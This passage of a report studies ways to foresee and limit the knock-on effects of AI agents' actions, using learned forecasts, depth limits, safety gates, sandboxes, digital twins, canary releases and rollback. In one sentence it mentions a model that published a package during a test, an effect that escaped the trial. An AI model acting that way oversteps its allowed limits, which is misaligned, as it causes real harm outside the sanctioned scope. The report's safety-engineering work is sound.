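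A much simpler method, logistic regression, had the highest F1 of all on these changes. It used the type of change, the types of links and the number of steps to each dependent. The artificial systems probably suit this method better than real software would, because they break according to rules set by the type of change.

The main experiment tested whether training on outcomes improved an agent's decisions. A small language model with 3 billion parameters received a fixed change, listed the dependents it might break and chose which to update first. Its score, called the return, was

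*1 − 0.25 × (systems left broken) − 0.05 × (updates + 1)*

where the extra 1 is the cost of shipping the change. The researchers compared the untrained agent with their own version and two others, based on CWM and Qwen-AgentWorld. These are earlier models that predict what an agent itself will observe, such as the output of a command. The researchers rebuilt both with 3 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the original sizes, so the results say little about the originals.

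| Agent | Broken per task, artificial | Return, artificial | Broken per task, real libraries | Return, real libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.600 | 0.721 | 0.387 | 0.453 |
| CWM, rebuilt | 0.499 | 0.740 | 0.351 | 0.548 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, rebuilt | 0.447 | 0.754 | 0.360 | 0.571 |
| Software World Model | 0.363 | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.613 |

For the real libraries, a dependent package counts as broken if its own tests fail. The share of affected packages that the agent listed rose from 0.276 to 0.499. Under the return formula, the drop in failures accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.16 gain. The rest must come from making about three fewer updates per task, so the training seems to have helped mostly by showing the agent which packages it could leave alone. On the artificial systems, the whole gain came from fewer failures.

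The researchers did not compare their agent with one fine-tuned on ordinary coding data. They acknowledge that this comparison is needed to show how much of the gain came specifically from learning consequences.

Failures through hidden channels remained hard to predict in real software. Of 984 changes to libraries outside the training set, 137 caused failures that the graph missed. The model's F1 on hidden channels was 0.142, hardly better than reachability's 0.137. The model's score rose to 0.198 when the researchers added a description of how each dependent package used the changed code.

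### The error that more training cannot remove

Forecasts based only on the dependency graph have a minimum error, as the improvement from adding usage information illustrates. Suppose 100 companies have identical graphs in which billing reads the orders table, and each company renames that table's `qty` column. Billing breaks at the 70 companies where it uses `qty` and keeps working at the other 30, where it uses a different column. A predictor that receives only the graph and the change must give the same answer for all 100 companies, so it will be wrong for at least 30.

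The best prediction is 0.7. It is off by 0.3 in 70 cases and by 0.7 in the other 30, so its mean squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reachability always gives a prediction of 1, which has an error of 0.30. Training can reduce the error from 0.30 to 0.21 but no further.

Su and colleagues prove the general version. For any predictor *f* that uses only the recorded graph *G* and the action *a*,

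*E[ ‖1_B − f(G, a)‖² ] ≥ E[ Var(B | G, a) ]*

Here *1_B* is a list with a 1 for each component that breaks and a 0 for each that doesn't. The right-hand side is the variation in outcomes among systems with the same graph and the same change. Tolerant dependents and hidden channels both increase this variation.

A predictor can go below this minimum only with information from outside the graph, such as billing's code, its database queries or the result of a test run. The evaluated model receives the known health of components, but this helps only if it adds information about what will break. If a company's forecasts are close to the minimum, better records would improve them more than a larger model would.

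### When checking is cheaper than predicting

A forecast is worth using only if it saves money or reduces damage compared with trying the change. Su and colleagues tested whether forecasts do this on 40 planning tasks, in which the agent could pay to check single systems or run a canary. In this study, a canary is a trial run of the whole system that reveals the complete blast set. The returns below include the cost of the checks.

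| Method | Return | Spent on checks |
|---|---|---|
| Update everything reachable | 0.685 | 0 |
| Update according to predicted probabilities | 0.757 | 0 |
| Check dependents where the forecast is uncertain, at 0.01 each | 0.764 | 0.012 |
| Check every dependent, at 0.02 each | 0.780 | 0.092 |
| Check every dependent, at 0.01 each | 0.826 | 0.046 |
| Run a canary every time | 0.823 | 0.050 |
| Run a canary only when the forecast calls for one | 0.823 | 0.010 |

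Checking every dependent worked better than acting on predictions alone at both tested prices. The spending implies an average of 4.6 dependents per task. With that many dependents, checking them all would lose its advantage at about 0.025 per check, a tenth of the cost of a broken system. Checking everything could be much less worthwhile for a heavily used service. At 0.01 per check, checking all 14,084 callers of Meta's credential vault would cost as much as 563 broken systems.

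The forecast was most useful for deciding when to test. Running canary tests only when the forecast triggered them gave the same return as running them every time, for a fifth of the spending. A depth check could use forecasts in the same way, sending doubtful changes to a trial run before involving a person.

The experiment overstates how well checking works, because its checks always give the right answer, while real tests can miss failures. *BreakGuard* (2026) used language models to write tests for 89 library updates known to break a program that depended on them. The tests caught 30.3% of the breaking changes, at a median cost of about $0.09 per update.

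### From a blast set to a predicted depth

The Software World Model predicts a single transition, from the state before a change to the state after it. The predicted blast set includes indirect failures but not their order or depth. In the artificial systems, a failure spreads one hop beyond the directly affected services with probability 0.40. Those cascades are shorter than the one in the rename example, so the results are weak evidence about forecasting at depth 3 or beyond.

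A depth limit needs a number of steps, which Su and colleagues don't calculate. One could get it by looking up each predicted failure in the dependency graph and taking the greatest depth. A system that the change reaches only through a hidden channel has no recorded depth, so a cautious rule would treat it as over the limit.

The company would also have to decide how likely a distant failure must be before it counts. Checking each system separately against a threshold can miss a large combined risk. Suppose 20 systems lie beyond the limit, each with a break probability of 0.05. None reaches a threshold of 0.2, but if they fail independently, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all 20 instead rely on one service and fail only when it does, the chance is 5%. To handle both cases, the software can sample repeatedly and count the share of predicted blast sets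 that contain any system beyond the limit.

### Simulating three steps in order

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) studies a planner that simulates effects one step at a time. In its motivating example, which resembles the renamed column, a coding agent runs a valid database migration that silently removes a constraint that other services depend on.

Such a planner has to predict the result of an intervention, which can differ from a pattern in past data. Suppose the retailer's reports have shown zero sales only on public holidays, when a cancelled warehouse order did no harm. A model trained on those days might predict that a zero is harmless. But if the rename forces the report to zero on a busy trading day, the warehouse runs short. In causal inference, *P(y | x)* is the probability of *y* when *x* happens to occur, and *P(y | do(x))* is its probability when an intervention sets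 *x*.

Causal structure is not always necessary for getting this right. Madapathi notes that the two probabilities coincide if the model receives the full state and the action, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. With enough varied data, an ordinary model can then learn the effects of actions. Structure should help most when data are scarce or when an agent combines actions in new ways. Madapathi's causal model gives each variable *i* its own small neural network *f_i*, which uses only that variable's direct causes:

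*z_i(t + 1) = f_i(direct causes of i at time t) + noise*

An action that sets variable *i* replaces this equation with the chosen value. The other equations stay the same, so the effect spreads only through the learned links, one link per time step. The planner then works as follows:

1. It simulates each candidate action for three steps, applying the action only in the first.
2. It discards every candidate predicted to cross a safety threshold at any step.
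3. If no candidate remains, it defers.
4. Otherwise, it chooses the candidate with the best predicted progress toward the goal.

The planner blocks and defers actions much as a depth limit would, but its three-step simulation covers effects only up to depth 2, because the action sets its variable in the first step. The planner would therefore allow an action whose harm first appears at depth 3. A depth limit of 2 should stop that action, so enforcing the limit requires a forecast that extends at least one step past it.

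### Results on 10 and 20 variables

Madapathi tested the planner on seven artificial networks, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each network had 300 episodes with six candidate actions per episode, and in a quarter of the episodes none of the six was safe. The safety threshold applied to the variable with the most direct and indirect causes, so harmful actions often affected it through other variables.

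The results use two reference planners. The oracle simulates the true network, while the no-model planner predicts that nothing will change. If *v* is the share of episodes in which a planner causes a safety violation, its excess violations are

*(v − v_oracle) / (v_no-model − v_oracle)*

A score of 0 means the violation rate equals the oracle's, and a score of 1 means it equals the no-model planner's. On one network, the violation rate was 3.7% for the oracle, 37.7% for the no-model planner and 7.6% for the causal model, which gives the causal model a score of 0.11. The table shows averages for the causal model and the best ordinary forward model.

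| Network and action | Causal model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables, action sets two | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired comparisons. The evidence is stronger for actions that set two variables, which never occurred in training. For these actions, the causal model was safer than each alternative in at least 13 of 15 pairs on the 10-variable networks. It also reached the goal in 73% of episodes on those networks, close to the maximum of 75%, so its advantage did not come from deferring more often. The 20-variable results come from only two networks.

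Madapathi gave the best ordinary models a wrapper that set the changed variable to its correct value, so they had to predict only the effects of that change. The wrapper alone reduced one model's excess violations from 0.49 to 0.38. A developer can add the same kind of wrapper whenever a tool's definition states which resources it changes, as Kovalenko and Redchych's write footprints do.

The causal model failed when it had to learn its own internal (latent) variables instead of using the observed ones. Its excess violations rose to 0.68 with 10 variables and 0.90 with 20, worse than any ordinary model. An action on the third observed variable changed the model's third latent variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond. This favours building the retailer's model on the columns, order quantities and service statuses that actions and safety rules refer to.

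No planner came close to the oracle. Even with the true graph, the causal model's excess violations were 0.24 on 10 variables and 0.34 on 20. Most of the remaining error therefore came from learning each mechanism from noisy data and starting the simulation with noisy measurements, rather than from missing links. A company with a perfect dependency graph would probably still make some wrong forecasts for similar reasons.

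### The withdrawn 36-fold improvement

In an earlier version of the paper, Madapathi claimed that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Madapathi later reran the experiments, found two faults and withdrew the claim.

On the main network, the earlier model had learned an empty graph, missing all eight links between variables in the true graph. The paper measured the number of differences between the learned graph and the true one, so the result was 8. The first version presented this as a sign of accurate learning.

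The test did not reveal this because every action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model could pass without predicting any indirect effects. The unsafe values also lay outside the training range, which put the Transformer at a disadvantage. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. A fair test of cascade forecasts has to include harm that arises only through intermediate systems. Otherwise, a model with no dependencies can get a perfect score.

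### Giving the forecasts to an agent

Both studies are preprints, and neither tests a depth limit or forecasts changes to a company's live systems. Madapathi's experiments involve no language-model agents. In the main experiment by Su and colleagues, the trained model is also the agent, so the results do not show how well an agent would use a separate model's forecasts.

In another preprint, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine that question by testing four language models on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. Each agent worked without forecasts, with forecasts it could request, or behind a gate that checked proposed actions and sent risky ones back for revision. A depth limit would be this kind of gate.

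Optional forecasts did little to improve safety. Agents requested them in 25% to 47% of digital tasks, and safety scores fell for two of the four models. The gate raised all four models' safety scores on digital tasks by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On household tasks, however, the share completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for three. Agents with the gate also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on digital tasks as agents without forecasts.

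The researchers then altered the forecasts to see whether their content mattered. With one of the models, replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Reversing the forecasts raised the safety score to 90.1 but cut the completion score to 13.7, from 82.4 with normal forecasts. An agent that accomplishes very little has few chances to break a rule, so an experiment would need to compare a depth limit with a gate that blocks the same share of actions at random to show that the limit works because of its forecasts.

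## Trying an action in a copy or on a small part first

A trial runs part of a change and records what happens, whereas a learned forecast only estimates what the change would break. The company can pass the command through the system's checks without saving the change, run it in a copy of the affected systems, or apply it to a small part of the live system and wait. A trial can reveal more of a cascade when more of the dependent systems run during it.

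### Dry runs

A dry run processes a request as far as possible without making the change. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across groups of machines, offers one. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in default values, validates the request and passes it through admission controllers, which are plug-in checks that can reject or alter it. The server then returns the finished object to the user without storing it.

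A dry run catches errors such as an invalid field, a missing permission or an exceeded quota, but it does not reveal indirect effects. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from the documentation for the Kubernetes add-on Knative, explains that during a dry run no program starts and the server contacts no external systems. A similar dry run of the renamed column could confirm that `qty` exists and that the name `quantity` is free. It would report one change, at depth 0.

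The checks can have side effects because some call other programs. Under *KEP-576*, the feature's design document, Kubernetes rejects any dry run that would pass through a check not declared to support dry runs. An agent's tools would need a similar rule.

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, manages infrastructure through configuration files. Before changing anything, it produces a plan that lists the resources it would create, alter or delete. A plan can cover some indirect effects, because the files record which resources refer to which. But some values don't exist until the change happens, and the plan in HashiCorp's tutorial marks these as "(known after apply)".

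Unknown values can make a plan list updates that never happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a configuration in which Terraform must wait for one resource to change before it can read certain data. Terraform therefore marks everything that uses the data for a possible update, but may then update few of those resources or none. Reachability produces the same kind of false alarm. A plan also covers only what the configuration describes, so it would not list a line of billing code that reads `qty`.

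Plans can also go stale, so HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again before applying it, in case someone has changed the target system since an earlier plan. Terraform automates part of this check for saved plans. The HashiCorp forum answer *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that every snapshot of Terraform's records has a serial number, and that a saved plan includes the number of the snapshot it was based on. Terraform compares that number with the latest one before applying the plan. A depth check could similarly attach the dependency graph's version number to each forecast and repeat the forecast if the number had changed, but it would still miss a new dependency that nobody had recorded.

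### Sandboxes and digital twins

Indirect effects appear only if the dependent systems run. For a sandbox trial of the rename, the company would restore a recent copy of the database and start copies of the programs that use it. It would apply the rename and then run a day's work, including billing, the nightly report and the restocking decision. A second copy without the rename would do the same work. Billing would fail with an error, but the report would finish normally, and only comparing the two copies would reveal that the zero it reported was wrong. The observed depth is the depth of the furthest system whose output differs between the two copies.

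A digital twin is a copy or simulation that the operator keeps up to date so it is ready when an agent proposes an action. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) pairs a digital twin with language-model agents for industrial control. The framework simulates each proposed control action, and a validator prompts the agent again if the proposal fails.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a conceptual paper, proposes a digital twin of a data centre's computing, power, cooling and optical network. In one example, moving work between machines overloads a cooling circuit, and a whole rack slows down to limit the heat. Call traces would not record that dependency, but the twin could reveal it if its designers had modelled the cooling.

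For a single agent's workspace, such trials now add less running time than they used to. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that its snapshots added 14.5% to running time, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. *Planarian* (2026) takes a snapshot after every tool call. Its evaluation compared snapshot methods by replaying the same recorded agent calls with each one. On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian added 1% to running time, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On tasks that involved running and deploying software, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%. These figures do not show how well a trial predicts effects on systems outside the sandbox.

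### The digital twin in SENTINEL-RL

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a twin that looks specifically for cascading failures. The system helps security teams respond to intruders who use stolen credentials to move from machine to machine. An alert fires when one machine starts more than 25 logins within ten seconds. A trained policy then decides what evidence to gather, and a language model explains the recommendation to an analyst.

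The usual countermeasures against a network intruder can do serious damage themselves. For example, isolating a suspicious machine may disrupt far more than the intruder has if that machine is the organisation's only working DNS server. Before a countermeasure runs, a component called the Response Sandbox tries it on a lightweight copy of the current network and checks for cascading failures. The resulting impact report goes into the incident record. High-stakes steps, such as disconnecting a machine, also need an analyst's approval.

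The evaluation measured other parts of the system:

- Loading 24 million login records into the graph database took 14.2 minutes.
- Alerts fired after 2.31 seconds on average.
- On eight days of recorded traffic that the policy had not trained on, its precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.87. In other words, 91% of the events it flagged were real attacks, and it found 87% of the attacks.
- The median time from the first warning sign to a recommendation on the analyst's screen was 6.33 seconds.

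None of these results is a test of the twin. The published timings for the six stages add up to exactly 6.33 seconds, and none of the stages is a simulation. The policy chooses among four ways of gathering evidence and a final verdict, so its precision and recall measure how well it detects intruders, not how well it chooses countermeasures. The paper also doesn't explain how the twin simulates a failure, how many steps it follows or what result would block a countermeasure.

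A basic test would isolate machines one at a time in a laboratory network, record which services fail, and compare them with the twin's predictions. Su and colleagues collected their outcomes for code changes in much the same way. Until someone runs such a test, SENTINEL-RL shows that engineers consider the check worth designing but not how well it works.

### Language models that imitate tools

Working copies of tools take time to build, so some researchers use language models to imitate them instead. ToolEmu (2023) is an early example. When the agent calls a tool, a language model writes a reply the tool might have given, so no real email or payment goes out. *POLAR* (2026) notes that this emulation takes place before deployment. It was used to find risky behaviour in agents, not to check each live action.

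*Gecko* (2026) uses simulated replies to improve an agent's tool calls before the agent makes them for real. To test the replies, the researchers had a language model judge whether tasks had succeeded. The model recognised 96.7% of successes when the replies came from real tools and 91.3% when they were simulated. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out everything that a tool call changes, which is harder than judging whether a task succeeded. The test used 400 tool calls in 167 small software environments. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the complete starting state, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored state. The researchers compared these predictions with the results of running the code.

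When a call changed nothing, the models almost always predicted the state correctly. For the 300 calls that changed something, they predicted the complete new state correctly only 10% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. When a call made five or more changes, the share was about 3% to 12%, and many of the predictions listed no changes at all.

A common error was leaving out secondary updates triggered by the main action, which a cascade check needs to find. Often the reply didn't show that the prediction had failed. When predictions failed for calls with at least three changes, four of the models still wrote the correct reply 50% to 64% of the time. In the rename example, a simulated database could return "column renamed" while the simulated billing service kept running as before.

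The test is strict because it counts the whole state as wrong if one field is wrong, and some fields hold clock times that no model could predict. The models also ran without their extended reasoning modes. But real emulation is harder in one respect, since the model often has to infer the current state from earlier calls instead of receiving it.

Simulated tools written as code track state more reliably. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) converts real tool servers into Python functions and tests them automatically, which avoids much of the manual work. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared coded tools with the real ones from identical starting states. The coded tools' replies scored about three times as high for similarity to the real tools' replies as those of a baseline simulator, which tended to return generic error messages. But coded tools include only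 the effects written into their code, and similar replies are weak evidence that the effects on other systems match.

### How copies mislead

A copy can be wrong without showing any sign of it. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of such copies, warns that a confidently wrong copy can be worse than none. One cause of error is age, because copies go out of date just as forecasts do.

Load is harder to copy. In the AWS outage, the server manager could not recover because too many leases had lapsed at once. A test copy with a few dozen servers would probably have renewed all its leases within minutes, ending the cascade. People and outside companies are even harder to copy. The retailer, for example, has no copy of its supplier. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, finds that simulated websites and interfaces often model user behaviour,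 delays and interface changes poorly.

Engineers usually replace a missing system with a stub, a small program that accepts requests and returns a fixed answer, so the cascade ends there. If a copy contains working systems down to depth *m*, the trial can record a changed message reaching a stub at depth *m* + 1, but nothing beyond it. A copy that contains only the database and the billing service cannot show a depth above 2, so every change would pass a limit of 2. Enforcing a limit of *L* requires a copy with working systems down to depth *L* and stubs at depth *L* + 1 that record what they receive.

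Connecting the copy to real outside services would let the cascade run further, but it would also make the trial's effects real. One such effect was the package that Anthropic's model published during a test. A company therefore has to choose between a closed trial, which underestimates the cascade's depth, and an open one, which can cause the harm it was meant to predict.

### Canary releases

In a canary release, engineers avoid the problems of a copy by applying the change to a small share of the live system's machines or customers, often around 1%. For a set period, they compare error rates and other measurements between that share and the rest. They enlarge the share in stages if the figures stay level, and return it to the old version if they get worse. (Su and colleagues used "canary" more loosely, for a trial of the whole system.)

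A company can't rename a shared column for 1% of its customers, but it could keep both names for a while and hide `qty` from the programs whenever they handle that 1%. The billing failure would appear within minutes, and only 1% of invoices would be late. The restocking failure would probably stay hidden, because the nightly report would show sales only 1% too low and the restocking agent would order as usual. At full scale, the report would show zero sales and the agent would cancel the order. A canary can therefore miss any effect that starts above a threshold.

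The observation period also limits the cascade depth a canary can reveal. In the AWS outage, Lambda began to fail at depth 5 more than seven hours after the DNS record lost its addresses. Engineers who watched for an hour would have seen only the first few links.

Rare failures need many requests. If a change breaks a fraction *q* of requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* requests is

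*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

assuming that requests fail independently. For a failure that affects one request in 1,000, a canary that handles 500 requests has about a 39% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 requests.

*STRATUS*, a system of language-model agents that repair cloud services, follows the same pattern of acting, watching and backing out, but applies each repair to the whole affected system. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) score the severity of each state as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. STRATUS records the starting state, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands. STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

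STRATUS with GPT-4o solved nine of 13 repair problems in simulated cloud systems. A version that made only one attempt solved two, and a version that retried without undoing its failed attempts solved three. Undoing failed attempts therefore helped the agents succeed as well as limiting the damage, although 13 problems is a small sample. Evidence from live operations is less independent. According to the literature review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), every report of such agents in production comes from the operator that built them.

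The safety guarantee in STRATUS covers only the states before and after each set of commands. In one worked example, a failed repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Customers would still experience the period of higher severity, and the undo would not reverse anything they did in response. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when applications keep their own state or interact with outside systems.

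### Undoing a change that went ahead

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The rename meets the first two conditions because the old name is known and the company controls the table. It stops meeting the third when the supplier receives the cancellation.

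The simplest way to undo an action is to restore a snapshot, but this also removes every change made after the snapshot. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this on 300 tasks in which a valid later change had to survive the undo, and restoring the full snapshot lost the later change every time. Restoring only the values that the first change touched worked in all 300 tasks when the later change was elsewhere, and in 159 of 300 when it affected the same part of the system. Checking that the old state has returned would not reveal the loss. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database experiments, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it, and the database then looked the same as it had at the start.

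Databases handle part of this with transactions, which group several changes so that all of them take effect or none do. That works because one storage engine controls all the data. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that an agent may edit files, insert database rows and call a web service in a single task, and each system keeps its own versions or none. The paper finds no studies of coordinated rollback across such a mix of systems. It adds that undoing one agent's work must not undo another's, which becomes harder when both agents write to the same systems.

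When a company can't restore the earlier state, it can compensate. In the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, each step of a long job has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs these actions in reverse order. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. Neither fully undoes the original action, since the recipient has read the first email and the company has paid the fee.

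Few agent systems can do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for dealing with effects outside the agent, such as a completed payment, were even rarer.

### Emails, payments and the edge of the company's control

With payments, an agent also may not know whether its action took effect. If the connection drops after the provider takes a customer's money but before the confirmation arrives, an agent that tries again may charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in workflows that included payments and messages. Two small open models completed 83.5% of trials under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they succeeded in 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. With simple retries, 53.3% of all trials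 produced a duplicate effect.

A payment provider can prevent duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a label that identifies repeated requests as the same one. On the three services in the main test that supported these keys, the agents recovered every time and produced no duplicates. Sending a key to services without this support made no difference. Recovering from a lost confirmation therefore depends on the outside party, as undoing an action would.

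Restoring the agent itself can cause the same error. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before a payment won't remember paying and may pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment, and keeps a record of earlier attempts. That record could warn the agent, but it would not reverse the payment.

In each of these cases, the company can roll back only the systems that come before the first one it does not control. If that first outside system is at depth *e*, the company can restore the systems on that branch at depths 0 to *e* − 1, but has to ask for help or compensate from depth *e* onward.

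| Action | First outside party | *e* | What the company can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the column | Supplier | 3 | The column, the report and the restocking agent's records | A lost delivery slot |
| Email a customer | Recipient | 1 | Its own mailbox | A message the customer may have read |
| Charge a card | Payment provider | 1 | Its own accounts | The charge, until a refund arrives |
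| Edit a private scratch copy | None | None | Everything | Nothing |

A depth limit of 2 would stop the rename but could allow the email and the charge, although both leave the company's control at the first step. Setting the limit at the last step the company controls would stop all three but might also stop many other actions. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 fell into the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when one of them reviewed 148 of the 536 tools with AI assistance, he agreed with about half of the labels and rated most of the other tools as harder to undo.

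The company can also delay an effect before it leaves the company's control. If outgoing cancellations wait an hour before they reach the supplier, staff who notice the zero in the morning report can restore the column, rerun the report and withdraw the cancellation. The supplier is still at depth 3, but the company has an extra hour to prevent the loss by rolling back. The delay also makes every legitimate cancellation arrive an hour late.

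## Why forecasts weaken with each further step

A forecast that the rename will break billing depends on one prediction. A forecast that the retailer will lose its delivery slot depends on three: the report will show zero sales, the restocking agent will cancel the order, and the supplier will give the slot to someone else. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 73%. With ten predictions, it falls to 35%.

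Real errors are rarely independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, cites evidence that agents' failures cluster at a particular stage of a task and follow measurable warning signs. Forecast errors may cluster too, for example around a poorly understood system that many chains pass through. Multiplying probabilities therefore gives only a rough estimate of how fast confidence should fall.

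### How a small error grows

A more exact result holds for forecasts of quantities, such as the number of units on order. Suppose a model's forecast of the next step from the true current state is off by at most *ε*, and that when two inputs differ by *d*, the model's outputs differ by at most *g* × *d*. The number *g* is called a Lipschitz constant.

The first forecast is off by at most *ε*. The second starts from that slightly wrong result, so the old error becomes at most *gε*, and the new step adds another *ε*. After *k* steps, the error is at most

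*ε(1 + g + … + g^(k−1)) = ε(g^k − 1)/(g − 1)*

or simply *kε* when *g* is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that this constant plays a central role in multi-step prediction error. The table gives the largest possible error for *ε* = 0.01, as a share of a normal day's order.

| *g* | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
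| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 1.13 |

If each step adds a 1% error and *g* is 1.5, the total error could grow to about 5% after three steps and to more than the whole order after ten. With *g* at 0.5, the total never exceeds 2%, however long the chain. When the links differ, their constants multiply. In a chain with constants of 2, 0.5 and 1.5, an error at the start grows by a factor of at most 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5.

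The bound is often pessimistic because it assumes that every step adds the largest possible error in the same direction and that every link amplifies errors as much as possible. In practice, some errors cancel. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four learned models in simple simulated environments, and the error grew exponentially in only one of them. Error growth also depends on the model's design. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal values, made errors compound much less. The paper's bound grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

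Rules with thresholds are harder to forecast. Suppose the restocking agent cancels the next order whenever reported sales fall below 100 units. If the true figure will be 101, a forecast of 99 is off by only 2% but wrongly predicts that the agent will cancel the order. No finite *g* describes such a rule, because an arbitrarily small difference in the input can change the output completely. Many rules in company software have this form, including those for alarms, credit checks and automatic failovers.

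### How far ahead a forecast can go

Even a perfect model starts from imperfect measurements. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow roughly exponentially until two almost identical starts lead to unrelated outcomes, although nothing in the system is random. This sets a prediction horizon, beyond which a forecast is too inaccurate to use. If the initial measurement error is *δ*, each step multiplies it by about *g*, and the largest acceptable error is *T*, the horizon is

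*k = ln(T/δ) / ln g*

With *δ* = 0.01, *T* = 0.5 and *g* = 1.5, the horizon is about 9.6 steps. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends it by 5.7 steps, and a second tenfold improvement adds only another 5.7. If each step tripled the error, the horizon would be 3.6 steps, and a tenfold improvement would add about two.

Most business software is not chaotic in this strict sense, but small differences in timing can still change the outcome. The AWS outage depended on which of two copies of a program finished first. Even with a complete description of the software, a forecaster would have needed to know in advance how late one copy would run to predict the outage.

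According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), no known remedy eliminates compounding error, but some reduce it by periodically correcting the forecast with new observations. A depth check that runs only once, before the action, has no new observations to use. An agent that works in stages can make the first change, observe the systems at depth 1 and forecast again from there, as long as the first stage does no lasting harm.

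### Language models as simulators

Experiments with language models show how forecasts change as a model predicts further ahead. A "step" in these experiments is usually an action or a period of time, not a causal link. One action can set off several links within a step, so a ten-step simulation does not correspond to a cascade depth of 10. The experiments are still useful because they test what happens when later predictions depend on earlier ones.

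*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early example, WebDreamer, built for agents that use websites. Before the agent clicks anything, a language model describes what each candidate action would do, and a second model call scores the imagined result as complete, on track or incorrect. On 100 tasks on live websites, WebDreamer with GPT-4o succeeded in 37% when it simulated one step, compared with 26% for an agent that did not simulate. When it simulated two or three steps, its advantage over that agent was smaller.

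Gu and colleagues traced the decline mainly to the actions that the model generated after the first. These were often convenient clicks that the predicted page did not offer, so every option seemed to lead somewhere reasonable and the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones. A depth check could fail in the same way if its model wrongly predicted that someone would notice the zero in the report and correct it, which would end the predicted cascade at depth 1 on that branch.

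Newer models also lose accuracy as they predict further ahead. In *Imagine to Act* (2026), the quality score of a model that predicts computer screens fell from 70.71 after one step to 48.84 after ten. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of a simulated company's cash, subscribers, business customers' seats and open issues. They included a simple method that predicts no change from the last observation.

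| Method | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.11 | 74.63 | 59.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.67 | 81.31 | 69.46 |
| Wang and colleagues' model | 93.76 | 88.07 | 81.73 |

GPT-5.2's score fell by 23 points, but the no-change forecast's score fell by 31. Skill is the share of the no-change forecast's error that a better forecast removes. GPT-5.2 removed about 26% of that error at one step and 25% at ten, so its skill hardly changed while its accuracy dropped. The specialised model's skill rose from 37% to 55%. A forecast can therefore still be useful at a step where it is no longer accurate enough to justify approving an action automatically. These figures slightly favour GPT-5.2 because the researchers chose its prompt using the test cases.

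Part of the specialised model's advantage comes from how it handles earlier predictions. An ordinary step-by-step simulator feeds each predicted state back in as the next input. Wang and colleagues' model instead lists the changes for all the steps at once, and ordinary code then applies them to the starting state. To test how errors persist, they inserted a false statement that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. The step-by-step version lost 8 to 14 points at every distance from one to ten steps, while the specialised model lost 1.7 on average. The step-by-step version's loss neither grew steadily with distance, as it would with *g* well above 1, nor faded.

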